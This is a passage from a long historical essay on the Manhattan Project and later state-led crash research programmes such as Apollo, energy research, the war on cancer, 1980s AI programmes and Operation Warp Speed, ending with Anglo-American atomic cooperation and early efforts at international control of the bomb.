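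The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* explains why the project's leaders lost confidence in the centrifuge. The spinning tubes shook violently at certain speeds, seals leaked, and motors and bearings broke. By autumn 1942 the machine Jesse Beams had built at the University of Virginia achieved only 60 per cent of the separation theory predicted, so a plant making 100 grams a day might need 25,000 centrifuges instead of 6,000. In November the leaders approved full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion and the electromagnetic method but not for the centrifuge, and in January 1944 Groves decided that the centrifuge did not justify further work.

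In the early 1950s Gernot Zippe and Max Steenbeck, prisoners in the Soviet Union, solved the centrifuge's mechanical problems. They balanced the tube on the tip of a needle, let it find its own axis in loose bearings, and spun it with electromagnetic fields. According to Ord, the resulting centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Wellerstein reports that R. Scott Kemp, a specialist in nuclear weapons policy, concluded that the Americans could have built such a machine during the war, because all of these techniques were older than the Manhattan Project. Kemp's earlier article, *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (2009), described the centrifuge they abandoned as "still-immature".

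Wellerstein's explanation is that the project tried many methods but usually gave each one to one laboratory under one eminent scientist. If that person chose the wrong design, nobody else was trying a different one. This does not fully fit the centrifuge, because Columbia University and Westinghouse worked on it too. Reed, in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*, found that pilot machines had come close to the predicted enrichment before the work ended, which suggests Groves may have stopped a design that was starting to succeed. The mistake did not keep the Americans from getting the bomb, because they were already building plants for two other methods.

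### Luck and the MAUD report

The American commitment also depended on chance. Oliphant flew to the United States, officially to discuss radar, but also to ask why nobody had answered the MAUD report. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, he found Briggs "inarticulate and unimpressive". He then visited Lawrence at Berkeley, and Lawrence took up the cause in Washington. Ord counts Oliphant's visit among the events that led to the American commitment.

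Oliphant was not the only source, since Bush had already seen a draft, but information alone had not persuaded Bush to do much. Reed records that in June, when Briggs proposed spending $583,000 over six months, Bush's committee approved $241,000, although Bush already knew that the British were coming to regard a bomb as almost certainly feasible. Nobody knows how much longer he would have hesitated if Lawrence and others had not pressed him. With a delay of a few months, the war could have ended before the bomb was ready, though some country would surely have built one later.

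The Americans were lucky in other ways too. They found the Pennsylvania coke only because a graphite company had been looking for a way to make better electrodes. Ord suggests that if they had known from the start that plutonium from a reactor would not work in a gun-type bomb, they might have abandoned plutonium before anyone had made progress on implosion.

### How Groves ran the project

Norris gives most of the credit for what followed to the Army Corps of Engineers, which was used to very large projects. Between 1940 and 1942 Groves had overseen more than $8 billion of army construction, four times the cost of the bomb. He had the president's support and total authority over the programme. He kept his staff small, did most business by telephone or face to face, and did not base decisions on committee reports. He set completion dates that he was "sure could not be met", so that nobody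 would relax. His 1958 rules for other crash programmes included putting one man in charge, giving him absolute authority and defining the objective simply.

Szilard (1944), who worked on the project, complained in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* that administrators had "crippled" the scientists' work from the start and had probably thrown away the American lead. He was wrong about the lead, but the three slow years before Groves took over support much of his complaint. Groves's rules, such as dividing the work into compartments, also did not apply everywhere. Los Alamos, the part of the project that most needed insight, worked more like a university than an army, with a weekly meeting at which scientists from the whole laboratory discussed its problems. Lenfle describes how Groves accepted the meeting for the sake of morale.

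### Six conditions

No single source gives the following list. It combines what Ord, Norris, Lenfle and others found, with some inference where they are silent.

1. The basic science is known. Norris describes the solutions as resting on "well-founded but largely untested theories". This covers fission and the chain reaction but not every later step, since Gillier and Lenfle, in *Experimenting in the Unknown*, found that the implosion team lacked theoretical knowledge it needed.
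2. The goal is one object with a clear test. Norris calls the objective "finite, and well defined". At Trinity everyone could see whether the device worked.
3. The sponsor is also the user. A wartime report by the Military Policy Committee, the small group that supervised Groves, put the committee in charge of both making the bombs and planning their use. Nobody had to find customers or persuade the public to adopt the product.
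4. One authority commands money and priority. Norris and Lenfle both stress this. Park and colleagues give an example from 1942, when a physicist on the project offered a graphite manufacturer the highest priority rating in the war economy, and the government took over the firm's production capacity within a week.
5. Parallel routes are affordable. The evidence comes from Ord and Lenfle. The United States could pay for several methods at once and survive a wrong choice about one of them.
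6. Nobody outside has to consent. No source says this in so many words, but it follows from what the project did. Britain and Canada were willing partners, Congress did not ask questions, and the bomb would explode whether or not any rival agreed to anything.

Comparing the countries gives direct evidence that two of these conditions mattered. Germany lacked a single authority with money and priority, and Britain could not afford even one full production route in wartime. The other four conditions held more or less equally in all five countries. All five knew about fission, would have used their own bomb and did not need an enemy's permission. The wartime race therefore cannot show what happens when a programme has a vague goal, depends on outside customers or needs other people's consent.

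### Could anyone have known in advance?

The conditions may look obvious only because the bomb worked, a result Wellerstein calls "near-miraculous". In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading atomic scientist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". In 1939 Niels Bohr, the most famous scientist after Einstein among his peers, said that nobody could make a bomb without turning the United States into "one huge factory". In May 1941 an official American review, Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee*, recommended only six months of intensified effort.

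Ord concludes that eminent scientists' dismissal of an idea is much weaker evidence against it than people assume. That goes too far if it rests on cases like Rutherford's, because people remember the ridiculed ideas that succeeded and forget the many that failed. It is more useful to ask what each sceptic doubted. Rutherford spoke in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, and without that basic science a crash programme would have had nothing to build. Bohr's objection, like Heisenberg's in 1942, was about the scale of industry required, and Bohr later joked that the American plants had proved him right.

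Nobody could judge what a bomb would cost. Reed describes a further review, from November 1941, which forecast bombs within three or four years for $80 million to $130 million. The timing was right, but the true cost was more than fourteen times the higher figure. Ord compares a government to a bidder in an auction where the losers also pay, because a government that spent too little would lose the money and get no weapon. When the bombing of Hiroshima proved that the weapon was possible, the Soviet Union expanded its programme at once.

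So the objection is strongest against the condition that parallel routes are affordable, because Roosevelt could not have known in 1941 what they would cost. Officials could already check the other conditions. They could read the physics in the MAUD report, and they could see what would count as success, who would use the weapon, who could give orders and whether anyone else had to agree. What they found made the bomb a reasonable gamble for a country that could afford many times the cost its advisers had predicted.

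## How have other large state-led research programmes turned out?

Unlike the Manhattan Project, later programmes can show how such an effort turns out when its goal is vague or when outsiders have to buy or accept the product. Five of the best known are the Apollo moon landings, American energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s, the "war on cancer" that President Richard Nixon began in 1971, the Japanese and American artificial intelligence programmes of the 1980s, and Operation Warp Speed, which sped up the making of Covid-19 vaccines. Of these, only Apollo and Warp Speed did roughly what their sponsors had promised.

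### The moon and the oil shocks

In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit, and in April 1961 it sent up the first person. Six weeks later President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the moon and bringing him home "before this decade is out". The United States did not yet have the technology. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) reports that NASA and its contractors employed about 41,000 people in 1960 and about 411,000 in 1965, more than three times the Manhattan Project's peak payroll. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, and five more crews had landed by the end of 1972.

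The Congressional Research Service lists five official goals for Apollo, including "preeminence in space", which could not be measured. But Kennedy's goal of a Moon landing had a deadline and a result that people could watch on television. NASA developed the rockets and flew them itself, so it did not have to satisfy outside buyers. It also worked in public, with money Congress voted openly, which suggests that secrecy was not essential to the Manhattan Project's method.

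NASA's engineers compared on paper the main options for reaching the moon, rather than building several complete systems. In 1962 the agency chose one, in which a small lander would separate from a mother ship in lunar orbit. This fits the RAND economists' conclusion about the bomb, that parallel work is useful when nobody knows enough to choose, because Apollo's engineers did know enough.

The energy programme began with the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Congress folded the Atomic Energy Commission, which had inherited the Manhattan Project's plants, into a new energy research agency, and created the Department of Energy in 1977. President Jimmy Carter called the effort the "moral equivalent of war". The Congressional Research Service compared the programme's cost in 2008 dollars with those of the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

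| Programme | Total cost | Fiscal years | Average per year | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | 5 | $4 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | 14 | $7 billion | 0.4% |
| Energy research at its height, 1975–80 | $40 billion | 6 | $7 billion | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 35 | $3 billion | 0.1% |

At its height the energy programme spent as much per year as Apollo had, and by 2008 it had spent more in total. A shortage of money is therefore not a good explanation for its disappointing results, although it took a much smaller share of the economy than Apollo did.

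The Congressional Research Service points instead to the goal and the customer. The government wanted a variety of energy sources, commercially competitive products, and less environmental damage, and these aims could conflict. Coal, for example, was plentiful in the United States but polluting. The best-known failure was the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 to support large projects that companies considered too risky. It closed in 1986, after oil prices had fallen sharply and the Reagan administration had shown little enthusiasm for it.

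In 2009 supporters of a bill called the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence proposed more exact targets. Four of the seven set a limit on price or cost. Biofuel, for instance, could cost at most 5 per cent more than the petrol it replaced. Another target was a way to store carbon dioxide with at most a 1 per cent chance of escape over 5,000 years, which no test could confirm within a lifetime. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by 256 votes to 172.

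### One customer or millions

*Technology policy and global warming* (2010), by the innovation policy scholars Mowery, Nelson and Martin, gives the fullest explanation of why the customer matters so much. They wanted governments to spend more on clean technology, but they thought the Manhattan Project and Apollo were the wrong models because in both cases a government agency had paid for a technology that only the government would use. The army dropped the bombs and NASA flew the rockets, so each could put up with a product that was expensive and awkward to operate.

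Power companies, car makers, dairy farmers and households have to adopt clean energy technology, and most of them already own something that works. Buyers compare a new machine, whose reliability and running costs are uncertain, with an old one that engineers have been improving for decades. The first version of almost any complex technology does badly in that comparison. The technology improves partly because people use it and report problems, so slow adoption also slows improvement.

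A company that burns coal does not pay for the damage its emissions cause, so coal looks cheaper than it is and investors expect little demand for alternatives. Mowery and colleagues therefore wanted a tax or cap on carbon emissions, along with subsidies for early buyers like those Germany gave for rooftop solar panels. They also expected resistance from fossil fuel producers, who stood to lose far more than anyone had lost from the bomb project or Apollo.

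Governments raised energy research budgets when oil was expensive and cut them when it became cheap. Private investors, already nervous about the oil price, then had to worry about the budgets as well. Britain, for example, started an alternative energy programme after the 1970s oil crisis, and Margaret Thatcher's government cut it a few years later.

Mowery and colleagues proposed American public research in farming, medicine and computing as better models. Farm research was spread among the states, with advisers who showed growers how to use new methods and told researchers what growers needed. In computing, the armed forces paid high prices for early chips and machines. Manufacturers learned from those orders, costs fell, and civilian sales grew rapidly from the late 1950s. Britain and France also had experimental computer networks by the early 1970s, but the American one, ARPANET, was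 larger and connected a wider variety of institutions, which helped people find new uses for it.

Mowery and colleagues chose the three fields because they had gone well, so the fields don't show how often such policies work. They did also include British farm research, which had done much less well. The computing case limits their argument too. Computing started with a government customer and later gained millions of private ones, so a programme can start in the Manhattan style if other buyers will want the product once it is cheaper.

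### Operation Warp Speed

A government can also buy on everyone's behalf. In May 2020 the US health and defence departments launched Operation Warp Speed, which *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* describes as a "Manhattan Project Style project". It aimed to have 300 million doses of a safe and effective Covid-19 vaccine by January 2021.

The method was close to Groves's. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the government backed vaccine candidates that provoked an immune response in different ways, so that if one approach failed, others could still work. HSToday, a security news site, reported that the programme was spending more than $10 billion on six candidates. Central managers could release money quickly, and companies began large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running.

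Vaccine developers normally wait for good results from one stage of testing before paying for the next, because each stage costs more than the one before. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* explains that public money let companies run some stages in parallel. The government also ordered doses before it knew whether they would work. For example, it agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once the company had a working vaccine. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts total purchase orders at $29.2 billion, though that probably includes orders placed after the first approvals.

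The first COVID-19 vaccines were ready within about ten months of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. The previous record for getting a vaccine from the laboratory into use was four years, according to *Lessons for the HIV response from structural innovations catalysed by COVID-19*. GAO reported that regulators had authorised two vaccines by February 2021. Operation Warp Speed missed its target of 300 million doses; manufacturers had delivered only a fraction of them by the end of January.

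Warp Speed sped up the testing and manufacturing of vaccines that scientists had already designed. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a 2026 article, argues that the decisive breakthrough was organisational, because the main types of vaccine existed before the pandemic. The dates partly support this. Scientists at the company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after China shared the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received it on 16 March, two months before Warp Speed began.

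But it could do so only because the science was ready, and the NIH had helped pay for the earlier research behind Moderna's type of vaccine. Researchers worked for decades on an HIV vaccine without finding one that reliably protected people. They did not know how to make one, and advance orders and overlapping trials would not have solved that problem.

Buying the doses solved only part of the adoption problem, because people still had to agree to be vaccinated and millions of Americans refused. *Maintaining Warp Speed* adds that the programme was temporary, reactive and limited to Covid-19. After the first vaccines, it turned to buying and distributing doses and did little to prepare for the next disease.

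### Cancer and thinking machines

In his State of the Union address of January 1971, Nixon said he wanted to turn the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" against cancer. Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December. According to Mowery and colleagues, Congress also pressed the NIH to use more contracts, which specify results and dates, instead of grants, which leave scientists freer to follow what they find.

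Contracts had worked for reactors and rockets, where engineers could specify in advance what they needed. In 1971 nobody could do this for a cure for cancer. Biologists had not yet identified the human genes whose mutations drive tumours, and cancer is a large family of diseases that respond to different treatments. There was also no clear test for whether cancer had been "conquered". President Barack Obama launched another national effort against cancer in 2016, and President Joe Biden renewed it in 2022 under the name Cancer Moonshot.

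The AI programmes of the 1980s had more definite goals but similar problems. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, planning to produce computers within ten years that could reason and converse in ordinary language. The project relied mainly on one approach, running programs written as statements in logic on many processors at once. Its researchers built machines that worked this way, but few customers wanted them, because ordinary computers were getting faster and cheaper every year and ran the software people already had.

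The US Defense Department's research agency began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan. The agency planned a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage naval battles. The programme supported useful work on parallel computing and speech recognition, but it ended in 1993 without producing the machine intelligence its planners wanted.

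Strategic Computing had a military customer waiting and at least one clear test, which was whether a vehicle could drive itself across rough country. But it lacked the basic science. Much of the AI research of the time depended on experts writing down their knowledge as rules. The systems that later learned to drive and converse did so mostly from huge amounts of data, on far more powerful computers. A generous budget and a firm deadline could not make up for the missing science in ten years. The Japanese project did quickly encourage other governments to start their own programmes. Britain also began one in 1983.

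### The moon and the ghetto

Shortly before the launch of Apollo 11, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led a group of poor black families to meet Thomas Paine, the head of NASA. Abernathy told him that the money for Apollo would be better spent on feeding people. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*, Paine answered that poverty was so great a problem that "it makes the Apollo program look like child's play". He said NASA would cancel the launch if that would solve poverty.

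Richard Nelson, who co-wrote the energy paper, made this contrast famous in a 1977 book, *The Moon and the Ghetto*. Yaqub (2015) restates Nelson's question as why people could put a man on the moon but not improve life for those in the ghetto. Part of the answer may be that governments cared less about the ghetto, and Yaqub accepts that the difference is partly political. But progress has also been slow in some fields where many people wanted it. Nelson (2011), in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, observed that medicine had learned to prevent or cure many deadly diseases, while methods of educating children had improved little.

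Some of the difference comes from how easily people can test and copy an idea. An aircraft designer can try a wing in a wind tunnel, and a factory can then make thousands of identical ones. But a teaching method that succeeds in one classroom may depend on the particular teacher and children, so another school may copy the lesson plan and get a different result.

In a 2008 article in Nature, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for judging when technology can fix a social problem. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains them by comparing vaccines with the teaching of reading.

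1. The technology must contain most of what connects the cause to the effect. A vaccine works in nearly everyone who receives it, even when the health system that delivers it is badly run.
2. People must be able to judge the results by criteria that few of them dispute. Doctors, parents, insurers and schools can then act together without agreeing on much else.
3. Research should improve a standard technique that already exists. Vaccination was more than two centuries old and had begun with folk wisdom. The teaching of reading has no comparable technique, and no method has won lasting, general acceptance.

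Warp Speed satisfied all three of Sarewitz and Nelson's rules. The war on cancer did badly on the third, because in 1971 doctors had no general treatment to improve. Energy research produced devices that worked, but "energy independence" failed the second rule because people disagreed about what would count as achieving it. Sarewitz and Nelson wanted governments to keep working on problems that fail the rules, but to describe the research honestly, as a long-term search for knowledge with a significant chance of failure.

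The six conditions drawn from the bomb project give a similar picture.

| Condition | Apollo | Energy research | War on cancer | 1980s AI | Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science known | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| One object with a clear test | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Sponsor is the user | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| One authority over money and priority | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
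| Parallel routes affordable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody outside has to consent | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The two AI programmes had different sponsors and differed in how much they depended on consent. Strategic Computing was meant for the armed forces, while the Fifth Generation depended on computer companies and their customers choosing to adopt its technology.

Known science and a clear test distinguish the successes from the disappointments. Money to try several routes does not, because all five programmes had it. Warp Speed also shows that a programme can succeed when outsiders have to accept the product, at least if most of them want it and the government pays. But several of the entries are debatable, and hindsight may bias both the entries and the list of conditions.

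### The failures that people forget

People who call for a new Manhattan Project usually mention the bomb and Apollo, but rarely the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. The five programmes here are also a biased sample, because all of them became famous. To estimate fairly how often crash programmes succeed, we would need a list that recorded each one when it began, including those that lost their funding before many people had heard of them.

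Even for a famous programme, it is hard to know what would have happened without it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* argues that large, sudden increases in research spending differ so much in their politics and purpose that each needs its own case study. It also describes a harm that people tend to overlook because it comes after the celebrations. Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and then held it nearly flat. Laboratories had hired many young scientists, who now had to compete for money that was no longer growing, and the success rate for grant applications fell from 30 per cent to 12 per cent. Scientists in that position have good reason to propose safe projects. After Apollo, NASA's budget fell so far that in the 2010s it was probably lower than it would have been with steady growth.

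### Did the spending help the economy?

Economists can avoid part of this problem by comparing places that received research money with similar places that did not. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat did this for the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the American wartime agency run by Vannevar Bush. It paid universities and companies to research military problems such as radar.

The agency favoured places that were already inventive, so simply comparing them with other places would have been misleading. In *The roots of US innovation clusters* (American Economic Association, 2024), Gross explains that these places had produced more patents before the war, but their patenting had not been growing faster. He and Sampat therefore subtracted the pre-war gap and looked at how the trends changed. Their main example is Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of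 Technology ran a large radar laboratory. Patents there roughly doubled during the war and fell back when it ended. They then began to climb, while patenting in the rest of the state stayed fairly flat. The county later became the centre of the Route 128 technology industry.

Sampat takes this as evidence that research aimed at a practical problem can have lasting economic effects, though he warns that the war was an unusual shock. The research funding also widened the gap between regions, because the new industries grew where the money had gone.

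Kantor and Whalley asked the same question about the space race and got a less encouraging answer. NASA had looked for the most promising firms, which might have grown anyway. To get round this, the economists used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the technologies spaceflight required, so the list did not depend on which American firms NASA thought were about to succeed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties were already working on those technologies, and followed those local industries from 1947 to 1992.

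Kantor says in *Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025) that the favoured industries grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to others. Other industries in the same county did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties. Each dollar of spending added only about 30 cents to output. Firms hired more people and made more goods without becoming more productive. The effects were not much larger by the early 1990s, when new technology would have had time to spread.

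The 30-cent estimate calls for some caution. In the 2023 draft of the study, the estimated effect was $1.60 per dollar, about what economists find for ordinary government spending. In the published version, *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) described the economic effects as "only modest". A fivefold change between versions suggests that the estimate depends heavily on method. The finding of no productivity gains is more secure because it appears in both versions. Even so, the study covers only manufacturing and NASA's contractors. Kantor and Whalley acknowledged in the draft that it could miss benefits from NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres, as well as benefits that reached other countries.

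The two studies are compatible. Gross and Sampat counted patents, while Kantor and Whalley measured output and productivity, and a county can gain patents without gaining much output or productivity. The technologies also differed. Microwave radar was new in 1940, and the wartime laboratory trained people in a field that hardly existed. Kantor thinks the moon programme mostly combined and sped up ideas that engineers already had.

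If he is right, a crash programme that fits the six conditions well may be a poor way to stimulate the rest of the economy, because it relies on known science and concentrates on one product. Whalley advises judging such a programme by how much people value completing the mission. Kantor said that the geopolitical benefits of the moon landing were real (Florida State University, 2026). Most of the benefit of developing Covid-19 vaccines likewise came from the vaccines themselves.

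### When research pays off slowly

The cancer and energy programmes look better over a longer period. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising for about two decades after 1971 and has fallen substantially since. Much of the fall came from less smoking and earlier detection, but better drugs contributed, and some of them act on mutations that publicly funded biologists discovered. Mowery and colleagues count American biomedical research among the government's successes. Federal spending on this research rose from about $8 billion in 1984 to almost $29 billion in 2008, and the research trained the scientists that drug companies relied on.

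Some of the benefits of cancer research went to patients with other diseases. BioNTech, the German company that developed the Covid-19 vaccine with Pfizer, was founded in 2008 to work on cancer treatments. In energy, American public money in the 1970s and 1980s supported work on solar cells and shale gas extraction, both of which became important decades later.

This is a good defence of the research but a weaker one of the crash programme. Many of the gains came long after the surge in funding had ended, and some were not what the planners had asked for. Steadier funding might have produced them sooner, since swings in energy budgets discouraged the private investors the government needed. The defence also cannot be refuted unless someone sets a deadline for results, because almost any large research effort will eventually produce something useful.

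A defender could reply that steady funding was never available. Politicians may vote for large sums only when promised that the money will conquer cancer or end oil imports, and some of it then pays for useful science even if the promise fails. That may have been true in 1971. But when oil prices fell in the 1980s, the promise to end oil imports gave Congress little reason to keep paying for energy research that still needed decades.

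## What became of cooperation over the atomic bomb?

International cooperation was not the aim of the Manhattan Project or of any of the five later programmes. But the Manhattan Project's leaders had to decide how much to share with their wartime allies, and once the bomb existed, governments spent much of 1946 negotiating over whether to put it under the control of a world body.

### Britain, the junior partner

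In October 1941 Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, that their countries coordinate their atomic research or carry it out jointly. Britain was then ahead in the theory, and Churchill took two months to send a cool reply. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, counts this response among Churchill's graver errors in dealing with Washington. When Churchill proposed in June 1942 that the two countries pool everything on equal terms, the Americans were pulling ahead and had less reason to agree. John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British work, warned at about this time that Britain's knowledge was fast losing its value.

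The exchange of atomic information between the Americans and the British broke down that winter. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) discusses a December 1942 letter in which Conant told Bush that the only reason to share a military secret with an ally was to help win the current war. The British were not producing uranium-235 or plutonium, so he argued that teaching them how would not help win it. He thought Canada might withhold heavy water or uranium in response, but that the project could probably cope. He and Bush also suspected that the real British interest was in the commercial value of atomic energy after the war. In January 1943 the Americans restricted the exchange to the few areas in which British or Canadian help would speed up the bomb.

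Churchill took the matter directly to Roosevelt, and in August 1943 they signed the secret Quebec Agreement, which restored the collaboration. According to Lee, Churchill accepted in return that an American would command the landings in Normandy. The Atomic Archive's text of the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) commits the two countries never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell third countries about it unless both consent. Britain also gave up any commercial benefits beyond those that the American president considered fair.

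The agreement promised "full and effective interchange" in research, but only between people working on the same part of the problem, and it left the large plants to "ad hoc arrangements". Norris explains in a comment on Wellerstein's article that this wording let Groves keep the engineering from the British. They learned a lot at Los Alamos but saw almost nothing of Hanford. Their mission at Los Alamos never had more than about 30 scientists, but several of them led groups. One member, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy, so Conant had been right that sharing would make secrets harder to keep, although he had underestimated what the British could contribute.

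The partnership depended on personal understandings between Roosevelt and Churchill, and it didn't outlast their time in office. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, they agreed in a note that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* says that Roosevelt showed the note to none of his advisers, and that Truman knew nothing about it when he became president. In November 1945 Truman signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation" with the British and Canadian prime ministers. A State Department memorandum by Arneson, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, records that Truman later insisted this meant basic science and not the design of plants. Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, complained that the Americans were happy to cooperate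 over uranium supplies, which benefited them, but much less happy to share information.

Congress restricted cooperation in 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, also called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. The text in the Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* barred the United States from exchanging information with any country on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement when they voted.

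Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. It also had some leverage over the United States, because the two countries had been splitting new uranium ore equally and the British half was piling up unused while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 a new arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement, giving the Americans most of the ore and Britain information in nine areas. Congress relaxed the law in 1954, and wide-ranging agreements followed in 1958 and 1959.

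Lee discusses a newer view of the McMahon Act, which historians have often treated as a sudden break. In this view, the Act gave legal form to a policy the Americans had followed since a bomb began to look feasible during the war. Conant's letter and the loose wording of the Quebec Agreement support this view. The Americans shared most when Britain had something they wanted, whether that was theory in 1941, uranium in 1948 or a working bomb in the 1950s.

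### The race that Germany had left

Fear of a German bomb drew many scientists into the project, but Germany had given up on a full bomb programme by June 1942, three months before Groves took charge. In November 1944 Alsos, an American intelligence mission, found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little German physicists had achieved. At about the same time, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, learned from a colleague that there was no German bomb to deter, and he resigned. Ellsberg writes that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for that reason, and that officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why.

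Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that the Manhattan Project rushed to build an atomic bomb when no other country was racing to build one. He thinks its main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, since the United States would have struggled to justify spending 0.4 per cent of GDP on a bomb in peacetime. Without that rush, the first bomb might have arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953, when the prospects for controlling it could have been better.

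Belfield finds the same mistake in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and that November an official American study, the Gaither Report, warned that the United States was falling behind. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of these missiles within a few years. Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, thought a surprise attack so likely that he did not join its generous pension plan. By his account, new intelligence in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had about forty. By then the United States was already committed to a large build-up.

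A race based on a mistaken belief about a rival can also wreck an existing agreement. President Nixon had shut down the American biological weapons programme, but the Soviet Union assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. It signed the treaty and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

The builders of the atomic bomb could reply that they had no way of knowing in time. When Roosevelt approved the work in October 1941, the German army was running a uranium project, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and underestimating the project could have left Hitler with the only atomic bombs. Belfield largely accepts this and says the scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew.

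But the reply defends only the decision to start. By the end of 1944 the project's leaders had good evidence that Germany had no bomb. They had also spent about $1.3 billion and were still at war with Japan. The reply is also weaker for the missile gap, because the US Army and Navy had disputed the Air Force's numbers at the time. Belfield concludes that a country should find out whether its rival is really racing before starting to sprint itself. That is good advice, though a rival that is not racing may still refuse to let anyone check.

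### Bohr's appeals and the Franck Report

When Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec to tell third countries nothing about the bomb, the Soviet Union was fighting most of the German army. Churchill already saw the Soviet Union as a future threat. He told Vannevar Bush that unless the Americans and British worked together, "Germany or Russia might win the race" for a weapon they could use for blackmail. Stalin's spies were meanwhile telling him about the project, so the policy kept little information from him, but it did mean that Roosevelt and Churchill made him no offer to talk.

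Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and advised the scientists at Los Alamos, thought such an offer was urgent. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready and begin talks on controlling it. He thought no country could keep the bomb to itself for long, and that an early approach would build trust instead of destroying it with a surprise. In a later open letter to the United Nations, which the Nuclear Museum has published, he wrote that the need to prevent the threat posed by the bomb offered "quite unique opportunities to bridge international divergences".

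Bohr's July 1944 memorandum to Roosevelt called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but it did not explain how control would work. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that it contained no specifics on inspection, the order of the steps, or what would happen to existing plants and weapons.

Churchill was hostile. That September, he and Roosevelt agreed a note at Hyde Park that rejected any announcement to the world aimed at an international agreement and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. The Atomic Archive's collection includes the note as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), "tube alloys" being the British code name for atomic work.

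Days later Bush and Conant, who did not know what the two leaders had signed, drafted a proposal for an international organisation with access to every atomic laboratory, factory and military site in the world. They estimated that the Soviet Union could build a bomb within three or four years. According to the Department of Energy, neither Bush nor Stimson ever passed the proposal to Roosevelt. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years, and Byrnes wanted to use the American monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable.

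In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because the basic science was widely known and other countries could find uranium. They also argued that an unannounced attack on Japan would make it much harder to persuade other countries that the United States wanted to ban the weapon. Instead, they proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before observers from many countries. But they said that if the government thought an agreement unlikely, it might do better to keep the bomb secret longer, because revealing it would start the arms race.

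A panel of four leading project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied within days that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But the panel agreed that the United States should tell the Soviet Union before using the bomb, and the Interim Committee recommended that Truman do so and suggest future talks. On 24 July, at the Potsdam Conference in Germany, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not call it an atomic bomb or propose talks. Stalin said he hoped it would be put to good use against Japan.

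Nobody ever tested Bohr's idea, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Stalin already had scientists working on a bomb and might have treated an offer as a chance to learn more. But an offer in 1944 would have given away few American secrets, given how much Stalin's spies had already told him.

### A world owner for uranium

After Hiroshima, ideas like Bohr's became official policy within months. In November 1945 Bush proposed that countries first share basic science, then accept United Nations inspectors, and that the United States finally convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Byrnes, by then secretary of state, had found that the bomb gave him no advantage in bargaining with Soviet diplomats, and he took a version of the plan to Moscow in December. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that the Soviets surprised him by agreeing to a UN Atomic Energy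 Commission. But they insisted that it answer to the Security Council on security questions, which meant they could veto its decisions.

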